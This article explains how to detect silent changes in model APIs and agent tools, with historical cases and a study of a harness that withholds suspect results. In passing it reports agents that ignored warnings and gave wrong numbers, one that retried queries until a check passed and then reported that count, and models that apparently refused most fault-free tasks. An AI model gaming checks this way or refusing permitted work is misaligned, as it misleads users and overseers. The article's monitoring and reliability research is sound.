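distance  =  average similarity within the reference answers
           + average similarity within the API's answers
           − 2 × average similarity between the two sets
```

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the distance should be close to 0. To judge whether a distance is too large, the tester can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the original.

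With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the answers from 11 were distributed differently from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test.

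A different output distribution isn't necessarily a worse one. On coding problems, the distance between two services' output distributions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The 2024 audit also compared services with published weights at one time. A closed model has no published weights, but a user can compare its answers today with those from last month. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from OpenAI's own service.

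### Cheaper tests that run every hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made continuous monitoring much cheaper. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with others, so the researchers compared averages.

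In their benchmark of small changes to models, the method detected changes better than Model Equality Testing and cost about $0.14 a year for hourly checks, compared with $146. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it.)

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. The monitoring added up to 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly tests, so an ordinary test at the 1% significance level would have produced about 3,750 false alarms. The researchers instead counted a jump only if it was at least 12 standard deviations and also exceeded a minimum size. They couldn't confirm the changes, because two providers declined to give details and two didn't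 reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the replies. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same token, but a border input sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can make a border input produce only one of them.

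The monitor sent up to five border inputs three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model returns the same token all three times in 25% of cases. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so using several inputs makes the test much more reliable.

Daily checks over 23 days found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method found no border inputs for about a fifth of the endpoints tested, and a user may need to find new border inputs after each change.

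*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It compares the answers with a baseline and uses e-values to accumulate evidence of change across checks. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline. In trials, the monitor detected a new model, compressed weights and different serving software at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in randomness.

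In November 2025, checks of live services running the model Kimi K2 found no changes at Moonshot, its developer, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's version raised an alarm. A service that varies this much may be sending requests to a mixture of machines, which makes it hard to tell when a change happened. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a switch to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

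### Faults that Anthropic's users noticed

Providers can miss changes in their own models. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) dates one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 to 5 August 2025, about four weeks before the company opened the incident. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

Anthropic later described three separate faults, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers, one corrupted the choice of tokens, and one came from a compiler, the software that translates code for the hardware. The faults affected different models and machines at different rates, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it never reduces quality because of demand.

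In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a monitor's requests were equally likely to be misrouted, it would need to send 18 for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. For a fault that affected 1% of requests, it would need to send 299. It would also have to distinguish faulty answers from the model's normal variation.

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its coding agent and related products:

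- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, and told users so in the product.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter answers.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Drops this small are hard to detect. A tester would need about 3,800 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67% at the 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would usually take fewer.

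None of the three changes affected the API. A monitor that sent fixed prompts directly to the model would have found nothing wrong, because the changes were in the software around it. Catching them would have required running the fixed tasks through the same version of the coding agent that customers used. Anthropic now plans to have more of its own staff use that version.

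## Telling a change in the world from a fault in the tool

A drift alarm shows that a tool's results have changed, but not why. Suppose the average weight that the shop's agent receives from `get_parcel` rises by 40% in a week, from 2.75 to 3.85. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The world changed | Customers ordered heavier goods |
| The tool changed | The carrier switched from kilograms to pounds late in the week |
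| The agent's requests changed | Since an edit to its prompt, the agent looks up only parcels that might need a surcharge |
| The carrier corrected the tool | One depot's scales had been reading low, and the carrier has recalculated its old weights |

People easily overlook that a change may be a correction, in which case the new values are right and the stored ones are wrong. The Met Office's update to the Japanese ship records was one such correction.

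Investigators can err in either direction. In the 1980s, NASA scientists suspected an instrument fault when ozone really had fallen. In 2011, a team of physicists searched for an instrument fault for months without finding the one that was there.

### Low ozone readings that proved right

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried two instruments that measured the ozone layer using ultraviolet light. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a NASA account by Bhartia and McPeters (2018), the processing software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with altitude. The total ozone in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, where 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

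Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not process the readings for September and October 1983 until June 1984. The software flagged many of the readings over Antarctica as too low. The team first suspected the instruments, which had already degraded once, or the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but quickly ruled out both. Gavin Schmidt adds on RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, that the readings outside the polar region were normal, which would be odd for a failing sensor.

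The team then looked for ground measurements. The South Pole station had a good record, and its figures for October 1983 were normal, at around 300 units. That was about twice the satellite's values, so the satellite seemed to be wrong. But the station's staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and its scientists later withdrew the figures. The station's data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the NASA team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August.

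Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985, using ground measurements from Halley Bay. In *Interannual Variability of Total Ozone*, Bowman (1986) compared the satellite data with readings from Antarctic ground instruments and found that they agreed well.

NASA's software flagged the low readings, but NASA kept the data, and the December abstract predates the British paper by five months. Both facts contradict the popular story that the software discarded the readings and nobody noticed until the British paper appeared. It is less certain how closely anyone was watching. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours of processing. Farman, in an interview quoted in the comments on RealClimate, recalled that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". The abstract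 supports NASA's account of the order of events but doesn't establish whether the team noticed within hours.

Poor communication also caused delay. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values at Halley Bay. That centre worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it passed the question to the satellite team. The team couldn't have answered for another eight months anyway, because of the processing backlog.

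### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, seemed to travel faster than light. The European laboratory CERN sent them from near Geneva to a detector 730 km away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.44 milliseconds to cover the distance, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner.

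The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, so chance was an unlikely explanation. But neutrinos from a supernova in 1987, though much less energetic, had matched the speed of light about 10,000 times more closely than these did. In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), the experiment's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said that many months of checks had found no instrumental effect that could explain the result.

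In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which showed more precisely when each neutrino had left CERN. About 20 neutrinos again appeared to arrive early. The test ruled out one source of error, but it used the same timing system at Gran Sasso.

The fault was in that system. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, a paper they later corrected, describe how they found it. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the detector's main clock underground. In December 2011 the team measured the delay along this path again:

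| Measurement | Delay in nanoseconds |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 |
| 2011, as found | 41,068.6 |
| After reconnecting the cable | 40,994.1 |

A poorly connected optical cable let less light reach the underground clock, so the clock's electronics responded about 73 nanoseconds late. This put the clock behind and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. The team also found that the clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made the neutrinos seem up to 74 nanoseconds late and had hidden part of the cable's effect.

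The team still had to find out when the cable fault began. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, which had nothing to do with the beam from CERN. A thin part of the mountain lets some muons arrive almost horizontally and pass through OPERA and then another detector, LVD, about 160 m away. The time this takes shouldn't change from year to year. In about 1,200 days of data, the researchers found 306 such muons:

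| Period | Muons | Average time difference between detectors (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 |
| 2009 | 47 | 669 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 |

The difference jumped around August 2008 and fell back after the team reconnected the cable. Comparing the periods with and without the fault gives a shift of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, which matches the fibre measurement.

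All the neutrino data came from 2009 to 2011, when the fault was constant. Adam and colleagues compared neutrinos by year, by season, and by day and night, and found no significant differences. Those comparisons could have revealed a fault that came and went, but not a constant one.

LVD's three clocks had stayed synchronized, which suggested that OPERA was at fault, but the muons alone didn't prove which detector had shifted because all three clocks took their time from one master clock. The fibre measurement was more direct evidence. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, reported that seven neutrinos, timed by its own system, had arrived when light would have. After the corrections, OPERA's neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, well within the margin of error.

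### Reading the pattern of differences

Control engineers search systematically for the cause of a strange reading. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fault detection, which means establishing that something is wrong, from fault isolation, which means identifying the fault. Both use residuals, signals that should stay near zero unless there is a fault. Engineers often compute a residual by predicting one measurement from others and subtracting the prediction from the actual reading.

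Torres (2014), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines*, applies this to a water pipe with a flow meter and a pressure gauge at each end. If more water enters than leaves, the pipe may be leaking or one of the meters may be wrong. The two pressures, however, also predict how fast water should flow through a sound pipe, so an engineer can compare each meter with that prediction:

| Comparison | Leak | Inflow meter wrong | Outflow meter wrong |
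|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow with outflow | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Inflow with the flow predicted from pressure | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| Outflow with the flow predicted from pressure | Differ | Agree | Differ |

Each cause now has its own pattern, except that a pressure fault at either end makes both predictions wrong, so the three comparisons can't show which end has the fault. Torres therefore adds two more residuals, each leaving out one of the pressure readings.

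Torres tested the method on a 200 m pipe by opening a valve to imitate a leak and altering recorded readings to imitate faulty sensors. The residuals showed the expected patterns. The method assumes only one fault at a time, whereas OPERA had two faults that partly cancelled each other.

The shop can draw up the same kind of table for the 40% rise, using its log of requests and answers and its own scales:

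| Comparison | Heavier goods | Switch to pounds | Agent looks up different parcels | Carrier corrects old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average, this week and last | Differ | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Old requests, new answers and stored answers | Agree | Differ | Agree | Differ |
| Same parcels, tool's current answers and shop's scales | Agree | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| Average of all parcels on shop's scales, this week and last | Differ | Agree | Agree | Agree |

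The rise in the average that raised the alarm is the same in every column. Repeating old requests narrows the four explanations to two. If the answers have changed, the cause is either a switch to pounds or a correction, and the shop's scales show whether the new values are right. If the answers haven't changed, the scales show whether the shop's parcels got heavier or the agent looked up a different selection of parcels.

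Repeating requests is a simple form of what Sheikhi and colleagues call active diagnosis. The engineer chooses inputs that will make the possible faults look different, rather than only watching the system. They consider this particularly valuable when a fault's effects closely resemble ordinary disturbances, as a moderate rise in parcel weights does.

### Weighing two explanations with Bayes' rule

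The comparisons in the table are written as if they were certain, but real evidence only makes some explanations more probable than others. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more. Suppose the shop estimates, before looking at the week's results, a 1% chance that the carrier switched to pounds and a 5% chance that the mix of parcels really changed.

A switch for the whole week would raise the average by 120%, not 40%. But if the switch came when a third of the week's lookups remained, the average would be

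```
(2/3) × 2.75  +  (1/3) × 2.75 × 2.2046  ≈  3.85
```

The switch could have come at any point in the week, so any rise from 0% to 120% is about equally likely. The chance of a rise within 6 points of 40% is then 12/120 = 0.1. Suppose that the shop's past records show a rise of this size in about a fifth of real shifts, which gives a likelihood of 0.2. The odds are then

```
real shift : switch to pounds  =  (0.05 / 0.01)  ×  (0.2 / 0.1)  =  10 : 1
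```

At this point the shop should favour the innocent explanation. Its odds are 10 to 1, mostly because they were already 5 to 1 before the rise, which only doubled them.

The agent now looks up 20 delivered parcels from last month and divides each new weight by the stored one. Every ratio is 2.2046, apart from small differences due to rounding. If the carrier has switched to pounds, the chance of this result might be 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance that the carrier converted only new parcels. If customers simply ordered heavier goods, last month's parcels should weigh what they did before. The shop might put the chance of this result at 0.0001, to allow for something like a mistake in its own log. The odds become

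```
switch to pounds : real shift  =  (1 / 10)  ×  (0.9 / 0.0001)  =  900 : 1
```

If the shop had skipped the average and started with the old parcels, the odds would have been 1,800 to 1. Even if the chance of a coincidence were 100 times higher, at 0.01, the odds would still be 9 to 1 in favor of the switch.

The calculation compares only two of the four explanations. An agent that had started requesting pounds would see the same ratios, unless it repeated the old requests exactly. Test parcel T-1 can rule out a correction, because its true weight is 10.0 kg and the tool now returns 22.05.

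### Which tests to run first

The best test is one whose result would be likely under one explanation and very unlikely under the others. Cost matters too, so a sensible order for the parcel tool is:

1. Repeat old requests from the log, with exactly the same arguments. This takes seconds and separates a change in the tool's answers from a change in what the agent asks. Without a log, the shop can't run this test, so it needs to start storing requests and answers before anything goes wrong.
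2. Ask about something that cannot have changed. A delivered parcel, a finished month and T-1 are all suitable, but a count of parcels now in transit is not. The muons served the same purpose for OPERA.
3. Look for an exact conversion factor and a sharp date. Heavier orders would raise some weights more than others, whereas a change of units multiplies every weight by the same number. A ratio of 2.2046 suggests pounds, and a ratio of 1,000 suggests grams. A date is weaker evidence, because real events such as a sale or a new product can also start overnight.
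4. Read the release notes for that date. If the carrier publishes one release a month, a real shift would begin on a release day only about one time in 30, so a match raises the odds of a tool change by up to 30 times. A match would mean very little for a service that changes as often as Google's search engine. Finding no note is also weak evidence, since many silent changes never get one.
5. Consult a source with another origin, such as the shop's scales. This can settle questions that the tool's own answers can't, but it often costs more or takes longer. The NASA team had to wait months for a reliable figure from the South Pole.

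An independent source can also be wrong, as the South Pole station was in 1983. If it disagrees with the tool, one of the two has a problem, so the shop should check its scales with a known weight before it blames the carrier.

To measure how well agents make this choice, a test would need pairs of cases that look alike at first. In one case, the average would rise by 40% because the parcels were heavier, and in the other because the tool had changed. The tests described earlier mostly plant a wrong value and compare the agent's behaviour with runs where the values are ordinary and correct. An agent could do well on those tests by distrusting anything surprising, but it would then reject a real rise in parcel weights.

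### When the evidence cannot decide

According to *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020), one fault is isolable from another if some residual responds to it but not to the other. Without such a residual, collecting more of the same data doesn't help tell the faults apart. For example, a shop with no scales or other record of its parcels' weights can't tell whether its goods have become heavier or its tool has switched to pounds for new parcels only. In both cases, the tool returns the same weights as before for old parcels and higher weights for new ones.

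In the test on old parcels, a changed answer moves the odds by a factor of 9,000, while an unchanged one moves them by a factor of only 10. Suppose the 20 old weights had come back unchanged. That result is almost certain if customers ordered heavier goods, but it also has a 10% chance if the carrier switched to pounds, because the carrier may have converted only new parcels. The odds for a real shift would therefore rise from 10:1 to about 100:1.

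With some tools, the agent has very few ways to check a result. Suppose `count_parcels({"status": "in transit"})` falls from 400 to 340 overnight. The correct count changes every hour, so repeating an earlier request and comparing the result with the stored answer is not useful. If the shop has no second source and the carrier has published nothing, the agent's main remaining evidence is how often the count fell this much while the tool was known to be working.

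The agent can still report which explanations remain and which observation would tell them apart. For the parcels in transit, it could look up the status of a few that the shop handed over that morning. If the tool finds them individually but leaves them out of the count, the count is faulty.

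## Deciding what to do with a suspect result

It can take days to find out why a result looks wrong, but an agent usually has to act sooner. Suppose `get_parcel` returns 5.29 for parcel P-1042, a check fails, and the agent is about to apply the surcharge for parcels over 5 kg. There are seven options:

| Option | For P-1042 | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Pass on 5.29 as usual | The customer pays a surcharge by mistake |
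| Warn | Pass on 5.29 with a note that a check failed | The agent uses the number anyway |
| Retry | Call `get_parcel` again | The tool returns 5.29 again |
| Use another tool | Take the weight from the shop's packing scales | The other source has the same fault |
| Withhold | Remove the number and apply no surcharge yet | The number was right |
| Repair | Divide by 2.205 and use 2.40 | The shop has guessed the wrong cause |
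| Ask a person | Have somebody weigh the parcel | It takes time |

### When to withhold a value

Suppose a correct decision about the surcharge is worth €1 more to the shop than no decision, while a wrong one costs €20 in refunds and lost customers. If p is the chance that the weight leads to a wrong decision, the average gains are

```
release the weight  =  (1 − p) × 1  −  p × 20  =  1 − 21p
withhold it         =  0
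```

The shop should therefore withhold the weight once p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule in terms of confidence. If a wrong answer loses λ times what a correct one gains, one should answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). Here λ is 20, so the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%.

The idea is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work published in 1970, including a rule by C. K. Chow. In Chow's version, a correct answer costs nothing and every withheld answer costs a fixed amount. If withholding costs €1 and a wrong answer costs €20, the threshold is 1/20 instead of 1/21. Either version fits the description "a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as no answer", and the difference rarely matters.

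The harness only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. In Dip and colleagues' test of six new faults, the count identity flagged 122 counts, of which 79 were wrong, so p was about 65%, far above the threshold. If one result in 1,000 is faulty, about 5.4% of alarms from Outcome Monitors' learned rules are true, which is barely enough to justify withholding the result.

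Checking first is usually better in such cases. If somebody can weigh the parcel for €0.30, the shop gains €0.70 whether or not the tool was right. Releasing the weight at p = 5.4% loses €0.13 on average, and withholding it gains nothing. At that price, weighing the parcel is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.30/21, or about 1.4%.

Telling a model the penalties for wrong answers doesn't ensure that it follows the rule. Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, very hard exam questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still answered almost every question. When the researchers applied the rule in code, using each model's own stated confidence, GPT-5-mini's score under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below 0, the score for never answering,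 because they were overconfident and the rule let through too many wrong answers.

### The SilentGuard trial

Dip and colleagues compared several of the options in the table on the same tasks. Their own harness, SilentGuard, tests each result with the count identity and other checks, and repeats a call once if its result fails. If the new result also fails an exact check, the harness removes the number and tells the agent not to guess. From then on it accepts only a count that has passed the check, and it rejects unchecked counts from the agent up to twice before reporting that it can't determine the count. If the failed check is a learned rule, which might be mistaken, the harness leaves the number visible and adds a warning.

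The main benchmark has 36 tasks, each asking how many of 400 invented catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only the count, so an agent can't check it by reading the records. In the faulty runs, the catalogue did one of six things throughout:

- ignored the last condition
- ignored one of the fields
- treated "and" as "or"
- ignored the word "not"
- never reported more than 5
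- added 1 to every count

Seven models with downloadable weights took part: Phi-4, Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Ultra and three Llama models. Each attempted every task twice with each fault and twice without one. These are their average results:

| Method | Wrong, with a fault | Correct, with a fault | "Cannot be determined", with a fault | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
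| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the agent may say it cannot tell | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The improvement has three ingredients. The first is evidence that the result is wrong. To isolate its effect, Dip and colleagues had another language model judge each result, with or without the extra queries that test the count identity. They also varied whether the judge's verdict was only advice or made the harness block the result. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

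| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Also the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking and the extra queries each achieved almost nothing alone. Without the extra queries, the judge had no reason to reject a believable wrong count, and without blocking, the agent was free to ignore the judge's verdict.

The agents did notice the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They gave the number anyway, perhaps because they had learned that a guess is better than no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. Training can change this behavior. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025)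 penalized wrong answers during training and produced more or less cautious models by varying the penalty.

The agent also needs permission to give no number. Combined with a warning, this permission greatly reduced wrong answers, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Without evidence, 73.3% of answers were wrong even when the prompt urged caution and allowed the agent to give no number.

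Giving a model permission to abstain can also make it abstain more often without making it adjust to how confident it must be to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point.

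Enforcement, the third ingredient, made the outcome depend much less on the model. With SilentGuard, no open model gave more than 3.7% wrong answers. Removing the failed count also mattered. A variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible had 8.8% wrong answers, and 24.8% with one model. In about half of these cases, the agent kept trying different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

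Dip and colleagues later ran some of the methods on three versions of GPT-5.6:

| Method | Sol: wrong, with a fault | Terra: wrong, with a fault | Luna: wrong, with a fault | Average correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Agent told to run the check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Warning and permission | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
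| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Sol gave the most wrong answers without a guard but usually heeded a warning, while Luna did slightly worse when warned. When told to run the check themselves, all three models gave few wrong answers but also seem to have refused most of the fault-free tasks. Unlike the open models, they also lost accuracy on fault-free tasks in the warning conditions. The reason is unclear because the researchers ran these tests on a company platform and couldn't keep the logs. They added the tests after the planned experiments and made no predictions for them.

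### What withholding costs

SilentGuard lowered the share of correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost answers probably came from the fault in which the catalogue ignored "not", which sets off the check even when the agent's own count is right.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common faults are and what errors cost. If a quarter of tasks have a fault, Dip and colleagues' figures imply that adding SilentGuard reduces the share of tasks an agent answers from 90% to 67%, and the share of those answers that are wrong from 24.6% to 3.3%. At the costs in the surcharge example, the agent would lose about €3.70 per task without SilentGuard and gain about €0.20 with it.

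The 1.7% applies only to faults that the count identity could detect. On the six new fault types, which the researchers tested on the harness without a model, SilentGuard left 24.5% of counts wrong, compared with 61.1% without it. It also reduced correct counts from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining errors came from faults that kept the identity true.

Withholding a suspect number leaves the user without an answer, so it is better to give the agent a way to find the correct one. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine real research APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from comparing each parameter with the API's published list before sending the request. This check turned a silent failure into an explicit error, which let the agent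 correct its request. The check didn't help when the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for one API, because the parameter name was valid. In that case, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but the rate of correct answers was only 2.9%.

### Retrying and repairing

Retrying a call helps if the fault is brief. Some tasks in ToolMaze, the benchmark with long chains of tool calls, have a silent fault only on the first call to a tool. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice and kept the second response, agents completed 60.4% of these tasks, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. The researchers had predicted that SilentGuard would do about as well. In the catalogue tasks, where every fault was persistent, 74.4% of answers were still wrong with double calls, about the same as with no guard.

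Sending everything twice also repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per ToolMaze run, versus 0.24 with SilentGuard. A harness should therefore automatically retry only requests that read data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested a supervising model that was told to retry a timeout once or twice, not to retry when permission was refused, and to retry incomplete data once before treating it as unavailable.

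Repair is the most tempting option because it gives the user a number, but that number can be wrong and still pass its check. One version of Dip and colleagues' harness used other queries to recalculate any count that failed the check, and released the new count if it passed a check of its own. On the six original faults, this version gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. On the six new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts out of 216 and marked 49 of them as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts and marked none of the counts that failed the check as verified.

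Dip and colleagues also calculated how large the loss from a wrong answer must be, relative to the gain from a correct one, before withholding a value is better than repairing it. The loss must be more than 43.6 times the gain for the original faults, but only 0.8 times for the new ones. At a ratio of 20, the shop should repair faults it understands and withhold values affected by faults it doesn't.

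Dividing the parcel tool's weights by 2.205 is safe only while the tool returns pounds. If the carrier went back to kilograms, the same repair would turn a correct 2.40 into 1.09. Before each batch of repairs, the harness should call `get_parcel("T-1")` and divide only if the weight returned for that test parcel is 22.05.

### Whether the model or the harness should decide

Leaving the decision to the model makes the most sense when the alarm may be false and the agent has other ways to get the value. Panthi and Abdelfattah made the notes in Outcome Monitors non-binding for this reason. After a note, agents switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time, called some other tool 33.5% of the time and retried 14.0% of the time. A harness that only blocked the result would not have found those options. False alarms still did some harm. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the notes turned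 five successes into failures, though they also turned five failures into successes.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also supports letting the agent respond. Its supervisor could object to a final answer, but the agent could then revise and resubmit it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and invented ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version asked a language model whether each answer was invented, and 39 of its 118 objections were to correct answers, which would all have been lost if the objections had been final. The later version mostly used code to compare the answer with the tools' outputs. It helped least with data that looked complete but wasn't, where invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

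The harness should decide what to do with a suspect result if an exact check has failed, a mistake would be expensive, or the shop can't rely on the model to heed a warning. Even then, the harness can leave the next step to the agent. For example, SilentGuard withholds a number but never chooses a replacement.

For the parcel tool, a weight that breaks one learned rule should trigger a warning and a call for T-1. If T-1 returns 22.05, the harness should withhold every weight the tool returns and block surcharges based on them. The agent can still take weights from the packing scales. If it has no other source, it should tell a person: "The carrier's tool gives 5.29 for P-1042, but its weights are currently failing our test. I have not applied a surcharge." This meets the standard in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act. Under that standard, an agent with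 conflicting sources should report the disagreement and not carry out the disputed action, and it fails if it silently chooses one source.

### Correcting past results

Blocking new surcharges does nothing about the ones the agent has already applied. Suppose the shop discovers the switch to pounds on day 90 and knows that the weights were right on day 0. If it has stored the tool's responses, it can find the first bad day by repeatedly halving the range. Each check compares a few stored weights from one day with the packing scales' records for the same parcels:

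| Check | Day | Stored weights | First bad day is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Right | 46 and 90 |
| 2 | 67 | Wrong | 46 and 67 |
| 3 | 56 | Right | 57 and 67 |
| 4 | 61 | Right | 62 and 67 |
| 5 | 64 | Wrong | 62 and 64 |
| 6 | 63 | Wrong | 62 and 63 |
| 7 | 62 | Wrong | 62 and 62 |

Searching by halves takes at most seven checks for any range of up to 128 days, because 2⁷ = 128. This saves work when a person has to look up the records. If both sets of weights are already in a database, a program can compare all 90 days at once, which is safer because searching by halves assumes one lasting change. Searching by halves can miss a fault that came and went, or give a misleading date for one that spread gradually across the carrier's servers.

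Next, the shop lists every decision that used a weight from day 62 onwards. This is easy if the harness stored the identifier of the response behind each decision. At 40 parcels a day, 29 days of bad data affect 1,160 parcels. The agent surcharged every parcel with a reported weight above 5, but the weights were in pounds, so it surcharged parcels over 2.27 kg. In the weight distribution used for the drift tests, about 31% of parcels weigh between 2.27 and 5 kg, so about 360 customers are owed a refund. The list should also include indirect uses of the weights, such as monthly averages, rules learned from recent results and the reference period for drift tests.

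The shop recalculates the weights by dividing the stored values by 2.2046. If the defaults had changed instead, it would repeat each count, explicitly specifying every status. No formula can reverse a change in meaning or data source, so in that case the shop would need the packing scales' records.

The shop then compares each old decision with the one it would make now and acts where they differ. It should keep the original values so it can explain the refunds and undo a mistaken correction. It should also enter each corrected value under its original date. Public Health England instead added its missing COVID-19 cases to a later weekend's totals, which created a false jump in the series.

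Finally, the shop updates the contract. If the carrier confirms that it will keep using pounds, the required answer for T-1 becomes 22.05, and the harness converts every weight to kilograms before the agent sees it. If the carrier later switched back to kilograms without notice, T-1 would come back as 10.0 and fail the new contract. The harness would then stop converting.
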